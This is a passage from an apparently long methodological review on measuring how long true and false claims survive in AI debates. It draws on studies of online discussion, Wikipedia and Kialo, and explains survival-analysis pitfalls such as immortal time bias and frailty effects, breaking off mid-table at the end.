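A debater's own beliefs may affect the quality of its arguments and its chance of winning. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models for their opinions on 300 questions without an agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently when the wording changed. The models then argued both sides in three-speech debates judged by a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

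In the study's verdicts, all four models were more persuasive when they defended their own opinion. But when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments by the same model, it more often preferred those that went against the model's opinion. It rated them clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence.

The judge's own opinions may explain the verdicts. On a typical question, about 85% of its verdicts favoured the same side, whichever models were debating. If the judge and the debaters tend to share opinions, a model that defends its own view will often defend the judge's view too. Its success would then be weak evidence that sincere arguments are more persuasive.

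The ratings suggest how a real effect of polish could be hidden. Suppose debaters write more clearly when they defend claims they believe to be false, so that 70% of polished claims are false but only 30% of plain ones are. Suppose also that polish lowers the hazard from 0.20 to 0.17 for true claims and from 0.30 to 0.26 for false ones. The overall hazard would then be about 0.23 for both polished and plain claims, and a model that did not account for whether claims were true would show almost no effect of polish. Whether debaters write this way about factual claims is unknown, since the questions had no correct answers.

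Speaking order also affected the verdicts. When the models spoke in turn, the second speaker won far more often than expected by chance in every pairing except GPT-o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The second speaker could answer the first speaker's latest speech and had the final word. With three speeches each, the opponent has three chances to answer the first speaker's opening claims but only two to answer the second speaker's. Fewer replies could make the second speaker's claims look stronger, which is another reason to randomise speaking order.

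The study did not measure persistence, and its prompts forbade debaters to concede or abandon their position.

### Repetition and belief

People tend to rate repeated statements as more true than new ones, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *CogBias* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that found an average effect of half a standard deviation. A common explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. If so, repeated claims may last longer partly because repetition makes them more fluent.

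Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tested for the effect in four small language models. Each model acted as a social media user and read five short feeds that all contained the same statement. It then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The models rated truth, importance, interest and sentiment in separate runs, so that the researchers could tell whether repetition specifically made statements seem truer or raised every rating. The table shows how much higher the models rated repeated statements than new ones.

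| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Repetition raised Gemma's truth ratings more than its other ratings, as the illusory truth effect predicts. Qwen's importance ratings rose more than its truth ratings, which suggests a general preference for familiar statements. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings showed no significant change. An analyst therefore can't assume that repetition affects every debater or judge the same way.

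For the three models whose truth ratings rose, the gain was larger for statements that had received low ratings when new. At one of the two settings tested, the fitted line for Gemma predicts a gain of 1.6 points for a statement first rated 2, but only 0.1 for one first rated 6. If false claims seem less plausible at first, repetition might help them more. But Bouleimen and colleagues grouped statements by their initial rating, not by whether they were true. Nobody argued against the statements either, so a claim that seems truer after five exposures might still be rejected once someone raises a good objection.

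### A randomised wording experiment

To fill these gaps, researchers need an experiment that changes only the wording of a claim and then follows the claim through a live debate. They could begin with pairs of claims that differ in one fact, such as whether a depot can charge 25 buses overnight (true) or 40 (false). They would write each claim in four ways, shown here for the false one.

| | Hedged | Confident |
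|---|---|---|
| Plain | I think, but cannot be sure, that forty buses in one night is what the depot can charge. | I know, and can be sure, that forty buses in one night is what the depot can charge. |
| Polished | I think, but cannot be sure, that the depot can charge forty buses in one night. | I know, and can be sure, that the depot can charge forty buses in one night. |

All four sentences make the same claim about the depot and are nearly the same length. The hedge describes only the speaker's certainty, so it doesn't change the claim. By contrast, "The depot might be able to charge forty buses" makes a weaker claim, which could count as true even if the depot can charge only 25.

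A debater told to write more persuasively may also find better arguments, so this instruction alone doesn't isolate the effect of style. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) examined this problem with AI advocates in legal cases. In 14 of 20 set-ups, advocates had less influence on AI judges' verdicts when they received a summary of the arguments from the original case. This suggests that some of the advocates' influence came from the content of their arguments, not only their style.

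Before the debates, people who don't know the purpose of the experiment should confirm that the versions make the same claim and differ in fluency or confidence as intended. Automatic rewriting may change too little. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), rewriting personal narratives with GPT-5.4 lowered their perplexity by 22.6%, but rewriting them with Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered it by only 4.5%.

Each debate would start from the same opening statement, except that one claim would appear in a randomly chosen version. The models would then write all later speeches anew, so that the opponent could react to the wording. Because replies vary by chance, each version should appear in several debates. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* used a similar branching design to test the effect of tone. Its paired debates shared their first two turns and then received different instructions.

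That study also shows why the opponent's instructions must stay the same for all claims. Models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions and 10% to 19% under hostile ones, although they rarely changed their answers. If opponents of polished claims had friendlier instructions, those claims would meet less resistance for reasons unrelated to polish.

The author may reword the claim in later rounds, which may shrink the difference between versions. The analysis should still group claims by their original wording. Regrouping them by later wording would undo the randomisation, since an author might hedge a claim because the opponent had just weakened it.

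Randomly assigning wording would show how much it affects the survival of true claims and of false ones. Researchers cannot randomly assign truth, so if the two effects differ, the cause could still be something else about the claims, such as how plausible they seem or whether the author believes them. Researchers could measure both before the debates and include them in the survival model.

Assuming the hazards in the earlier table, three rounds and independent lifetimes, the experiment would need about 1,250 claim histories for an 80% chance of detecting the interaction at the 5% significance level. Detecting an interaction half as strong would take about four times as many.

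Testing the effect of repetition needs a separate randomisation. Researchers could take the claims that survive round 2 and add an extra restatement of the claim to a randomly chosen half of the debates. The other half would get an equally long restatement of a different point. Researchers would then measure survival from round 3 onwards, so that all the claims they compared had lasted equally long before the extra repetition.

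## What studies of online discussion and text offer

Nobody has yet run such experiments on claims in AI debate, but researchers have for years studied rumours, citations, forum threads and arguments among people. Some fitted survival models, while others only recorded what lasted or what was attacked. Their work is useful mainly because they had to settle practical questions that also arise in studying AI debate, such as how long a silence must last before it counts as an end.

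### Conspiracy claims on X

The closest precedent is *Language Mutations Sustain the Persistences of Conspiracy Theories on Social Media*, because it follows claims that many people word differently. The researchers collected 446,829 English posts about COVID-19 conspiracy theories from January 2020 to November 2022. They converted the posts into embeddings and linked any two with a similarity above 0.88. They counted posts joined by a chain of links as one claim, even if the similarity between the posts at the two ends was below that threshold.

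A claim counted as ended once nobody had posted it for 30 days, and its lifetime ran from the first post to the last. The study gives no rule for censoring. A claim last posted in mid-November 2022 had gone less than 30 days without a post when the data ended, so an analyst should treat it as right-censored.

About 79% of the claims ended within a day, and the researchers left these out. They fitted a Weibull accelerated failure time model to the rest because nearly all the covariates of interest violated the Cox model's assumption of constant hazard ratios. Claims whose meaning had drifted most in the first 24 hours lasted 27% longer than claims with no drift, but a smaller drift made no difference.

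The paper also describes this result as a 27% higher likelihood of persisting, which is a different quantity. In a Weibull model, the hazard ratio is the ratio of lifetimes raised to the power −k. In the study's models, k was about 0.7, so the hazard was about 15% lower (1.27^−0.7 = 0.85).

A post counted toward a claim's survival even if the person posting rejected the claim. The filter accepted any post related to a conspiracy theory, and one sample post in the study's prompts refers to the "same ppl who think covid comes from 5g towers". The researchers also attached the original post to each reply before measuring similarity, so a rebuttal would tend to be grouped with the claim it rebutted. If AI debates were measured this way, a debater could prolong the recorded survival of an opponent's claim by attacking it.

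The study's unit of analysis is also broader than a single debate claim. In one example, a post accuses the national media of pretending that child sex trafficking doesn't exist, and another accuses the Democratic Party of using trafficking as a cover. The study treats these as one claim whose actor has changed. But one accusation could be true and the other false, so a debate coder would end the first claim and start a second.

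The choice of unit can create a correlation between how often a claim changes and how long it lasts. Suppose three versions of an accusation follow one another and last ten days each. Under the looser unit, they count as one claim that changed twice and lasted 30 days, while under the stricter unit they count as three claims that lasted ten days each and never changed.

Claims whose actor, action or target changed lasted almost three times as long as others. But the researchers counted changes over each claim's whole life, and long-lived claims had more time to change. The early-drift result avoids this problem because the researchers measured drift on the first day and studied only claims that survived past that day. A debate study could similarly measure how much a claim's wording changes in round 1 and then compare survival from round 2 onwards.

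### Retracted papers and single words on Wikipedia

Wikipedia keeps past versions of its articles, so researchers can date when a statement was added and when it was removed. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, followed citations of retracted scientific papers. The event was a visible correction, either the removal of the citation or a warning in the text.

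A citation needs correcting only if the journal has retracted the cited paper, so the clock started on the date of the citation or the retraction, whichever was later. If an article cited a paper in 2010 and the journal retracted it in 2015, the clock started in 2015. If an editor instead added the citation in 2018, the clock started in 2018.

Of the study's 845 citations that needed correcting, Shi and colleagues excluded 83 that editors had corrected before the retraction. Editors corrected 484 of the other 762, and the researchers treated the remaining 278 as right-censored on 24 October 2024. The median time to correction was 1,344 days, or about 3.7 years.

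In a debate, the equivalent clock would start once the transcript contained both the claim and the evidence against it. Suppose Bob quotes the terms of a grant in round 1, and Alice misstates them in round 2. The clock starts when she makes her claim, even if Bob never challenges it. It measures how long a claim stands despite the evidence against it, but it leaves out claims that authors withdraw before the evidence appears. The 83 excluded citations made up 15% of all the corrections.

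Wikipedia editors often undo one another's changes, so a removal counted only if it lasted, though the citation could reappear for up to three revisions. A manual check confirmed the computed date for 94 of 100 sampled removals and 87% of the 103 warnings. The researchers fixed the errors they found but left 364 removals unchecked. At the same error rate, about 22 of these would have the wrong date.

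Treating removals and warnings as one event suits a study of what readers see. In a study of debates, it would combine two kinds of loss, because removing a citation without comment is like dropping a claim, while adding a warning is like refuting one.

RetractionBot flags retracted papers in Wikipedia's reference lists. After a flag, the hazard of correction was 2.34 times as high. The number of editors who had worked on the article made no clear difference. Pointing out a particular false claim in an AI debate might likewise do more to get it corrected than adding debaters. The effect could be much smaller in debates, though, because debaters usually read one another's speeches, whereas a Wikipedia editor may never hear of a retraction.

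*TokTrack* (Flöck, Erdogan and Acosta, 2017) tracks 13.5 billion individual words and symbols in English Wikipedia up to October 2016. For each one, the dataset lists the revision in which it first appeared and every later revision in which an editor deleted or restored it. This separates a word's first deletion from any later restoration, which DelibTrace's retention figures do not do.

Flöck and colleagues checked which words were still present 48 hours after an editor added them, and which were present in October 2016. The 48-hour measure gives every word the same exposure to editing. About 57% of all words ever added were still present in October 2016, but some had faced 14 years of editing and others only a few days. The share of claims standing at the end of a debate has the same flaw, because early claims face more rounds than late ones. A fairer measure is the share of claims that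 survive two rounds after they are first stated, counting only claims made early enough to face two rounds.

The dataset also shows how much editors fought over each word. Flöck and colleagues counted every deletion and restoration after a word's first deletion, excluding cases where editors undid their own work. The article on evolution had the highest total, with 7.5 million such actions on words still present in 2016. A survival analysis that treated the first deletion as the event would count every word behind this total as lost.

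A vandal who empties a long wiki article can delete thousands of words, and another editor may restore them within minutes. A study that counted only the first deletion of each word would make the text seem short-lived, and one that looked only at the final version would miss the dispute. A debate study can avoid both errors by recording how often each claim returns and how long it was absent.

Tracking words is still a poor substitute for tracking claims. Replacing "bus" with "coach" removes a word but keeps the claim, and adding "not" can reverse a claim without removing any words.

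### Wikipedia deletion discussions

Wikipedia editors also debate whether an article should exist. *Survival of the Notable* (Huq and Ciampaglia, 2024) covers 1,975,779 biographies, of which editors had nominated 84,366 for deletion by November 2023. A nomination opens a discussion, which ends after about a week in one of several competing events: an administrator deletes the article, keeps it, redirects readers elsewhere or merges it into another article.

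The study measured the time from creation to nomination separately from the time from nomination to decision. Articles that nobody had nominated by the end of the study were censored in the first measure. The second needed no censoring because every discussion in the data had reached a decision. Debate data would avoid censoring in the same way only if a judge ruled on every claim.

Administrators deleted 51% of the 80,480 biographies with a recorded outcome, kept 43%, redirected 5% and merged 1%. The "keep" category included discussions that ended without consensus, so an article could survive even if its defenders had not won. A survival analysis of debate claims should likewise separate claims the judge upholds from those the judge leaves undecided.

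Separating the two stages matters because the gap between men's and women's biographies reverses between them. The hazard of nomination was 26% higher for women's biographies, after adjusting for whether the subject was alive and how old Wikipedia was when the article was created. Once nominated, however, 45.9% of women's biographies were deleted, compared with 52.4% of men's.

Of all the biographies in the data, 2.4% of women's and 2.0% of men's were deleted, although women's were deleted less often than men's once someone had challenged them. These percentages are only illustrative, since they ignore how long each article had existed.

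Huq and Ciampaglia also conclude that discussions ending in the deletion of women's biographies take longer. They infer this from a lower hazard of deletion, which doesn't necessarily mean a longer discussion. If every discussion closed on the seventh day, the hazard of deletion that day would still be lower for women's biographies (0.459) than for men's (0.524), a ratio of 0.88.

The same mistake is possible with concessions in a debate. A lower hazard of concession for true claims could mean that debaters concede fewer of them, even if the concessions that do occur come just as early.

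### Talking points in live debates

Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, analysed 108 public debates from the American series Intelligence Squared. In each debate, two teams make opening statements, argue for about half an hour and then give short closing speeches. The audience votes before and after the debate, and the side that gains more support wins.

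For each side, the researchers picked the 20 words that most distinguished its opening statements from its opponents'. They then measured how much each side used its own words and its opponents' words during the discussion. This method tracks word use at different stages but does not record when a claim was lost.

Once the discussion began, debaters used their own opening words less and their opponents' words more, although they still used their own more overall. The drop was slightly larger for the eventual winners, but the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.08). Winners also took up more of the new points their opponents raised during the discussion than losers did, and the evidence for this was clearer (p < 0.01). Zhang and colleagues had annotators examine 50 such points. The side taking up the point was challenging it in 26 cases and supporting it in seven.

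A debater may stop mentioning an opening claim because the time is better spent attacking the other side. Coding such a claim as lost could make the winners' claims look weaker than they were.

The presence of a word can mislead too, because opponents may repeat it while attacking the point. In a debate about millennials, one side praised them for volunteering more than earlier generations. The other side replied that they volunteered to improve their college applications or to meet a school requirement.

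### Attacks on ChangeMyView

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to change it, and give an award to anyone who succeeds. In *Detecting Attackable Sentences in Arguments*, Jo, Bang and colleagues (2020) used the forum to distinguish sentences that were attacked from those that were attacked successfully. They counted a sentence as attacked if a direct reply quoted it, and as successfully attacked if the challenger then received the award.

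The main analysis covered 553,635 sentences from posts with at least one attacked sentence. Challengers attacked 29% of the sentences and succeeded against about 7% of those. The table combines these rates with published odds ratios. Its percentages for particular kinds of sentence are illustrative because they use the overall rates as baselines.

| Sentence | Odds ratio for attack | Odds ratio for success once attacked | Attacked | Successful if attacked | Successfully attacked overall |
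|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sentences | – | – | 29% | 7.2% | 2.1% |
| Cites a source | 0.53 | 1.17 | 18% | 8.3% | 1.5% |
| Tells a personal story | 0.70 | 1.09 | 22% | 7.8% | 1.7% |
| Has a negative tone | 1.34 | 1.00 | 35% | 7.2% | 2.5% |
| Expresses confusion | 0.97 | 1.29 | 28% | 9.1% | 2.6% |

Sentences that cited a source attracted fewer attacks, but those attacks succeeded more often. A model of loss alone would show only that these sentences were safer. People who challenge a cited fact may be better prepared, so the higher success rate doesn't prove that these sentences were harder to defend.

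Negative sentences were attacked more often, but the attacks were no more likely to succeed. Hedged sentences were slightly more likely to be attacked, and attacks on them were slightly more likely to succeed (odds ratios of 1.04 and 1.06 for an increase of one standard deviation in hedging).

Jo and colleagues also classified the reasons given in 156 attacks. Attackers called the sentence false in only 12% of them. The most common objection, at 19%, was that the sentence was true but did not support the main claim. An attack is therefore weak evidence that a claim is false, and a true claim may disappear from a debate because it is irrelevant. Recording the reason for each attack would let an analyst distinguish claims attacked as irrelevant from claims attacked as false.

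The study does not measure how long claims last. The award is also an indirect measure of losing a claim, because it shows that someone changed the author's view on the subject of the post, but the author may still believe the quoted sentence.

### Which comments are still justified

On the debating platform Kialo, each comment replies to one other comment, and users label it as supporting or attacking. In *Who has the last word?*, Boschi, Young and colleagues (2021) modelled which comments are justified, though not necessarily true, given the replies beneath them. A comment without replies is justified by default. A comment with replies is justified only if all of its supporting replies are justified and none of its attacking replies are.

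Suppose Alice makes a claim, Bob attacks it, and Alice attacks his objection. If the exchange ends there, her claim and her reply are justified and his objection is not. If Bob then answers her reply, all three statuses reverse, so his objection is justified and her claim and reply are not.

The model also gives the probability that a comment is justified at each distance from the original statement:

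p(h) = Σ P(k) × [q × p(h + 1) + (1 − q) × (1 − p(h + 1))]ᵏ, summed over all possible numbers of replies k

Here h is the number of steps from the original statement, P(k) is the probability that a comment has k replies, and q is the share of replies that are supportive. The bracket is the chance that a given reply leaves the comment justified. It is raised to the power k because all k replies must do so.

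Suppose that each comment receives two replies until the discussion stops, and 30% of replies are supportive. The last comments are justified by default, so their probability of being justified is 1. One level up, the probability is 0.3² = 0.09, because both replies would have to be supportive. At the next two levels it is 0.44 and then 0.27. If 70% of replies are supportive, the probability instead falls at each level towards the original statement, from 1 to 0.49, 0.25 and 0.16.

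Boschi and colleagues compared their model with 1,511 discussions on Kialo. Unanswered comments strongly influenced which other comments were justified, even when the researchers excluded the unanswered ones from the count. The last speaker's claims in a debate have the same advantage of going unanswered, so an analyst should record whether anyone still had a turn to answer them.

The model's treatment of support is too strict for many debates. If Alice gives three reasons for a claim and Bob defeats one, the model no longer counts her claim as justified, even though the other two may be enough. So adding support can only make a claim more vulnerable. The researchers accepted this strictness because they wanted a sceptical standard for online discussions, where trust is often low.

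### Why a thread's lifetime is not an argument's

In *An Approach to Model and Predict the Popularity of Online Contents*, Lee, Moon and Salamatian used Cox models to predict how long forum threads would last. They collected 140,524 threads from a forum for camera owners and 127,607 from a music forum on Myspace. They measured a thread's lifetime from its opening post to its last comment.

Lee and colleagues counted a thread as dead after five days without a comment on the camera forum, or two days on Myspace. They chose these limits because only 0.5% of comments arrived after a longer gap. But the camera forum had about 1.5 million comments, so about 7,500 arrived late. If each belonged to a different thread, about 5% of threads would have revived after being counted as dead.

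Debate researchers could choose a limit for silence in the same way, by checking in pilot debates how often claims return after one, two or three silent rounds. The pilots should be longer than the main debates, because a short debate can't reveal late returns.

The thread lifetimes show little about individual arguments. Suppose someone opens a thread by claiming that a certain camera focuses faster than its rivals. Another user posts test results the same day, and the first user concedes. The thread continues for three weeks because other users start discussing lenses, even though the opening claim lasted less than a day. In another thread, everyone accepts the opening claim after one reply and the discussion ends, so the thread is short even though its claim survives.

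A covariate could therefore have opposite effects on threads and claims. For example, disagreement may keep a thread going while leading people to give up more claims. Huq and Ciampaglia found that deletion discussions with more messages took longer, whatever the outcome, but this doesn't show whether editors kept defending the same arguments or moved on to new ones. Discussion length is uninformative in AI debates with a fixed number of rounds.

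### What carries over to AI debate

Many of the methods need only a complete record of what each participant said and when, which AI debates can supply more easily than social media can. Researchers can start timing a claim when it could first be lost, count a removal only if it lasts, and record every time a claim returns. They can also model whether a claim is attacked separately from whether the attack succeeds. As with Wikipedia articles, they need to allow for late entry and competing events.

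The rates and patterns are much less likely to carry over to AI debate. On X and in forums, people can stop posting at any time, often simply because they have lost interest. AI debaters usually speak in every round until the debate ends, and they may stop mentioning a claim because of limited space or tactics. The early disappearance of most conspiracy claims is therefore no reason to expect the same pattern in debates.

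Online platforms also control which posts people see. A claim that attracts early reactions may reach more readers, some of whom repeat it. The X study adjusted for likes, retweets and follower counts, but these don't fully measure how often the platform showed each post. In most AI debates, by contrast, opponents receive one another's speeches directly.

The participants' incentives differ too. People on ChangeMyView invite others to change their minds, and Wikipedia editors choose which articles to work on. AI debaters often must defend an assigned side and are told not to concede. A 7% success rate for attacks on a forum is therefore a poor guide to how often such debaters would give up a claim.

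The studies also cannot show whether true claims outlast false ones, even among people, which is the comparison that matters most for AI debate. The X study followed only conspiracy claims, and the citation study followed only retracted papers. Deletion discussions mostly concern whether a subject deserves an article. The studies of live debates, ChangeMyView and Kialo did not independently check which claims were true.

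## Checking that a survival difference is real

Even a study that carefully labels claims as true or false could report a difference in survival that isn't real. The difference can come from how an analyst measures a covariate or from unmeasured differences between claims. Both problems affect how to interpret published results on whole conversations and on conspiracy claims on X. The calculations with debate claims are illustrations.

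### Immortal time bias

Nobel Prize winners may seem to live longer than other scientists because they had to live long enough to win. *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* (Yang, Burgess and Schooling, 2025) uses this example to explain immortal time, a period in which the event being studied cannot occur by design. A scientist who publishes a discovery at 40 and wins the prize for it at 65 cannot have died in between. An analyst who counts those 25 years as time lived by a winner credits the prize with survival that came before it.

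Repetition creates the same problem in debates, because a debater can keep repeating a claim only while it survives. Suppose 10,000 claims face a hazard of 0.25 in each of five rounds. Each time a claim survives a round, its author repeats it with probability 0.5. Repetition has no effect on survival. Authors repeat about 5,956 of the claims at least once, and 38.6% of these survive all five rounds, compared with 1.8% of the other 4,044.

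The whole gap comes from the grouping. The 2,500 claims that fall in round 1 never had a chance to be repeated, so they are all in the "never repeated" group. That group loses 62% of its members in round 1, while the "ever repeated" group loses none. A claim that survives all five rounds has had five chances to be repeated, and only one in 32 such claims is never repeated.

### Counting only past repetitions

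The remedy is to regroup claims in each round, counting only repetitions from earlier rounds. Every claim starts in the "not yet repeated" group and leaves it in the round after its first repetition.

| Round | Not yet repeated: at risk | Lost | Already repeated: at risk | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 3,750 | 938 | 3,750 | 938 |
| 3 | 1,406 | 352 | 4,219 | 1,055 |
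| 4 | 527 | 132 | 3,691 | 923 |
| 5 | 198 | 49 | 2,966 | 742 |

Both groups now lose 25% of their claims in every round, which is the true hazard. The one-round delay is essential. If the count included the current round, 3,750 claims would count as repeated in round 1 and none of them would be lost in that round, while 2,500 of the other 6,250 would be lost, an apparent hazard of 40%.

The problem remains if an analyst follows repeated claims from their first repetition and the others from their first statement. The repeated claims then have the correct hazard of 25%, but the never-repeated group still loses 62% in round 1 because it contains every claim that fell too soon to be repeated. Yang and colleagues make the same point about studies that follow prize winners from the day of the award and other scientists from publication.

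Landmark analysis works better. The analyst picks a round, groups the surviving claims by whether their authors have repeated them so far, and measures survival from then on. After round 2 of the example, 5,625 claims remain, and 42% of each group survive the next three rounds. The method discards the 4,375 claims lost earlier. If repetition does affect survival, it can also introduce its own bias, since some weak claims may have reached the landmark only because they were repeated. *Addressing immortal time bias in precision medicine* describes landmark analysis as the leading approach in cancer research. It also cites a review of studies using national cancer databases, which found that nearly 40% of the studies at risk of immortal time bias did not adjust for it.

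Even a correctly timed count can mislead if the model assumes the hazard is the same in every round. *The hazard of using the Poisson model* warns of this in medical studies. Suppose 1,000 claims face a hazard of 0.40 in round 1 and 0.10 in round 2, and authors repeat half of the 600 survivors after round 1. Pooling the rounds gives a hazard of 33% for claims not yet repeated (430 losses in 1,300 claim-rounds) and 10% for repeated ones (30 in 300). Repetition has no effect in this example, and the pooled hazards differ only because all the repeated claims are in the safer round. Fitting a separate α for each round removes the difference.

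Past counts also do not remove ordinary confounding. Debaters may repeat the claims that are going well, in which case repeated claims would survive longer even if repetition had no effect. An analyst can adjust for attacks and other events in earlier rounds, but only assigning repetition at random would remove confounding from unrecorded reasons for repeating a claim.

### Cumulative drift in conversations

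In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li and colleagues found that abrupt changes between a user's messages raised the hazard of a wrong answer, while cumulative drift seemed to protect conversations. They calculated cumulative drift by adding up the changes in meaning between successive user messages:

D(t) = Σ [1 − cos(e(s − 1), e(s))], summed over messages s = 2 to t

Here e(s) is the embedding of message s. In the Cox model that let the effects of drift differ between language models, the hazard ratios for this total were all below 1, roughly 0.2 to 0.8.

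A running total can only grow, so long conversations end with larger totals than short ones. Whether this creates immortal time bias depends on how each survival model uses the total.

In the Cox models, the total in each round covers only the messages sent so far, and the comparison is between conversations in the same round. This rules out the simple form of the bias. The design of the benchmark that supplied the conversations also helps protect against it. *Firm or Fickle?* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025) used eight scripted challenges, shuffled into a different order for each trial. The script continued after a wrong answer, and the tested model's replies had no influence on which message came next, so holding firm could not lead to more drift.

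The accelerated failure time models are more open to bias because they use a single summary of drift for each conversation, and the paper doesn't say whether that summary stops at the first wrong answer. If it does, the total includes one change for a conversation that fails in round 2 and seven for a conversation that lasts eight rounds. Longer survival would then raise the drift total, so drift would look protective even if it had no effect. If the summary covers the whole script, every conversation contributes seven changes and this problem disappears.

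The published figures don't show which method the researchers used. The data contain 36,951 turns, which is not a multiple of eight or nine, so some conversations must contribute fewer turns than a complete script. Cutting conversations off at the first wrong answer would explain this, but so would missing replies.

Conversations in the top quarter for cumulative drift had a median survival of 4.2 rounds, compared with at least 7.8 for low-risk conversations. This counts against the idea that totals stopped at failure, because the top quarter should then contain mostly long conversations. It is also hard to reconcile with a protective effect. However, the accompanying table gives slightly different medians for each survival model, which suggests that the researchers grouped conversations by predicted risk and not by drift alone.

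Li and colleagues suggest that language models adapt after surviving several changes, or that the pressure on them decays. If the summaries stopped at failure, any protective effect in the accelerated failure time models would be weak evidence for either explanation.

A placebo test could detect such a bias. Researchers would give each conversation the message sequence of another one chosen at random, then calculate the summary with the same program, including any cut-off where the original conversation failed. Drift from one conversation cannot have protected another, so if it still appeared protective, the method of calculation would be at fault.

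Bogdanov and colleagues avoided the problem in their study of agents waiting for a reward. They assigned each agent's persona and other conditions before the episode began, so no covariate depended on how long the agent waited.

### Conspiracy claims that change

*Language Mutations Sustain the Persistences of Conspiracy Theories on Social Media* guards against immortal time bias in its early-drift result, but not in several other findings. The early-drift result comes from a landmark analysis with the landmark at the end of the first day. High early drift was associated with 27% longer survival in the main analysis and 28% longer survival in a check that shortened the measurement window to one hour.

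Early drift may reflect how much attention a claim attracted at the start. The researchers defined drift as the average distance between each early post and the first one, so a claim with only one post in the window has no drift. The survival model adjusts for the number of early posts and users, which reduces this concern.

The researchers state no early window for their findings about particular kinds of words. They counted a change whenever the share of words in some category, such as health or risk, differed by at least 50% between two consecutive posts. Claims that stay in circulation for weeks will usually have more posts, and therefore more chances to change. If every new post had a 10% chance of counting as a change, a claim with two posts would have a 10% chance of at least one change, and a claim with 21 posts would have an 88% chance.

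This could account for some large differences. One in five claims with a change in health words lasted 33 days, while one in five claims without such a change lasted 11 days. In the regression model, changes in the word categories with a clear effect were associated with lifetimes 30% to 122% longer. The largest of these estimates, for words about family and friends, is based on only 38 claims that changed. The results for changes of actor, action or target have the same weakness.

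The researchers repeated the word analysis with thresholds of 25% and 75% and still found longer lifetimes for claims that changed, so the result doesn't depend on the size of change required. But all three versions could count changes at any point in a claim's life, which gives long-lived claims more chances to qualify. The researchers also used the standard deviation of the changes, which doesn't automatically grow with the number of posts. Greater variation in health words still went with longer survival. Even this measure may favour long-lived claims, because a claim with two posts has only one change and so no spread.

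The researchers' explanation is that new wording restores novelty and revives old stories, which may well be true. A fairer test would measure changes in words and actors during the first day, as they did for drift.

### Hazards that fall although no claim becomes safer

The hazard can fall from round to round because weak claims leave first, even if no claim grows stronger as it survives attacks. This is the frailty effect described earlier. The table shows an example with 500 weak claims, which have a constant hazard of 0.5, and 500 strong ones, which have a constant hazard of 0.1. The analyst can't tell the two groups apart.

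| Round | Weak claims at risk | Strong claims at risk | Lost | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 250 + 50 = 300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 250 | 450 | 125 + 45 = 170 | 0.243 |
| 3 | 125 | 405 | 62.5 + 40.5 = 103 | 0.194 |

Weak claims make up half of the total in round 1 but less than a quarter in round 3, so the pooled hazard moves towards 0.1. Predictions about the whole group can still be right, since about 19% of the claims that reach round 3 will fall in that round. But the lower pooled hazard doesn't mean that any particular claim has become safer.

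Unobserved differences can also distort the comparison between true and false claims. Suppose that half of the true claims have a hazard of 0.1 and half 0.3, and that being false doubles a claim's hazard, to 0.2 or 0.6.

| Round | Hazard, true claims | Hazard, false claims | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.188 | 0.333 | 1.78 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.280 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 0.164 | 0.244 | 1.49 |

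The effect of falsehood seems to fade even though it stays constant, because the weakest false claims disappear fastest and those that remain are increasingly strong. Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, describe the same process in a hypothetical trial. Half of the patients carry an unknown risk factor, and the treatment halves everyone's hazard. By time 5, carriers make up 27% of the survivors in the treated group but 12% in the control group, which makes the treatment look less effective than it is.

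Depletion can also make an effect seem to grow. Dumas and Stensrud (2025), in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, imagine a treatment that halves the hazard for half of the patients and does nothing for the rest, who are at higher risk. The higher-risk patients leave the at-risk group sooner, so the overall hazard ratio falls from 0.83 in the first year to about 0.78 in the fifth. In more extreme cases, depletion can push the ratio across 1. According to *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*, the epidemiologist Hernán argued in 2010 that it could eventually make a harmful exposure look protective. False claims might likewise appear safer than true ones late in a long debate.

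Bartlett and colleagues note that the distortion is smaller when events are rare or the unmeasured differences are modest. Events may not be rare in debates, if the hazards are close to the 21% to 34% per round estimated for GPT-4.1 in DelibTrace.

Immortal time bias is unlikely in the Cox models, but unobserved differences between conversations could also explain why drift looks protective there. Suppose half of the conversations are fragile and half are sturdy. A large change in the user's message makes 60% of the fragile ones and 10% of the sturdy ones fail, and a small change makes 30% and 5% fail. If every surviving conversation then has a small change, 12.7% of those that first had a large change fail, compared with 15.6% of those that first had a small one. Earlier drift looks protective in this example because it removed more of the fragile conversations, even though no language model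 adapted.

Grouped data can help separate depletion from real change, as *Nonproportional hazards and unobserved heterogeneity in clustered survival data* discusses. Suppose each debate has two claims, and both have a hazard of 0.5 in half of the debates and 0.1 in the other half. A claim that survived round 1 then has a 39% chance of falling in round 2 if the other claim fell in round 1, but a 19% chance if the other claim survived. If all claims were alike and the hazard really fell with age, these two chances would be the same. The test works only for weaknesses that claims in a debate share, and it can mislead when one claim is a premise of the other.

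Dumas and Stensrud recommend survival percentages because a changing hazard ratio is hard to interpret. In the example where falsehood doubles the hazard, 45% of true claims and 22% of false ones survive four rounds. That 23-point difference describes what happened to the two groups and requires no assumption about why the ratio fell.

### Six checks

Each of the following checks looks for a different fault in a reported difference between true and false claims.

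| Check | Failure it detects |
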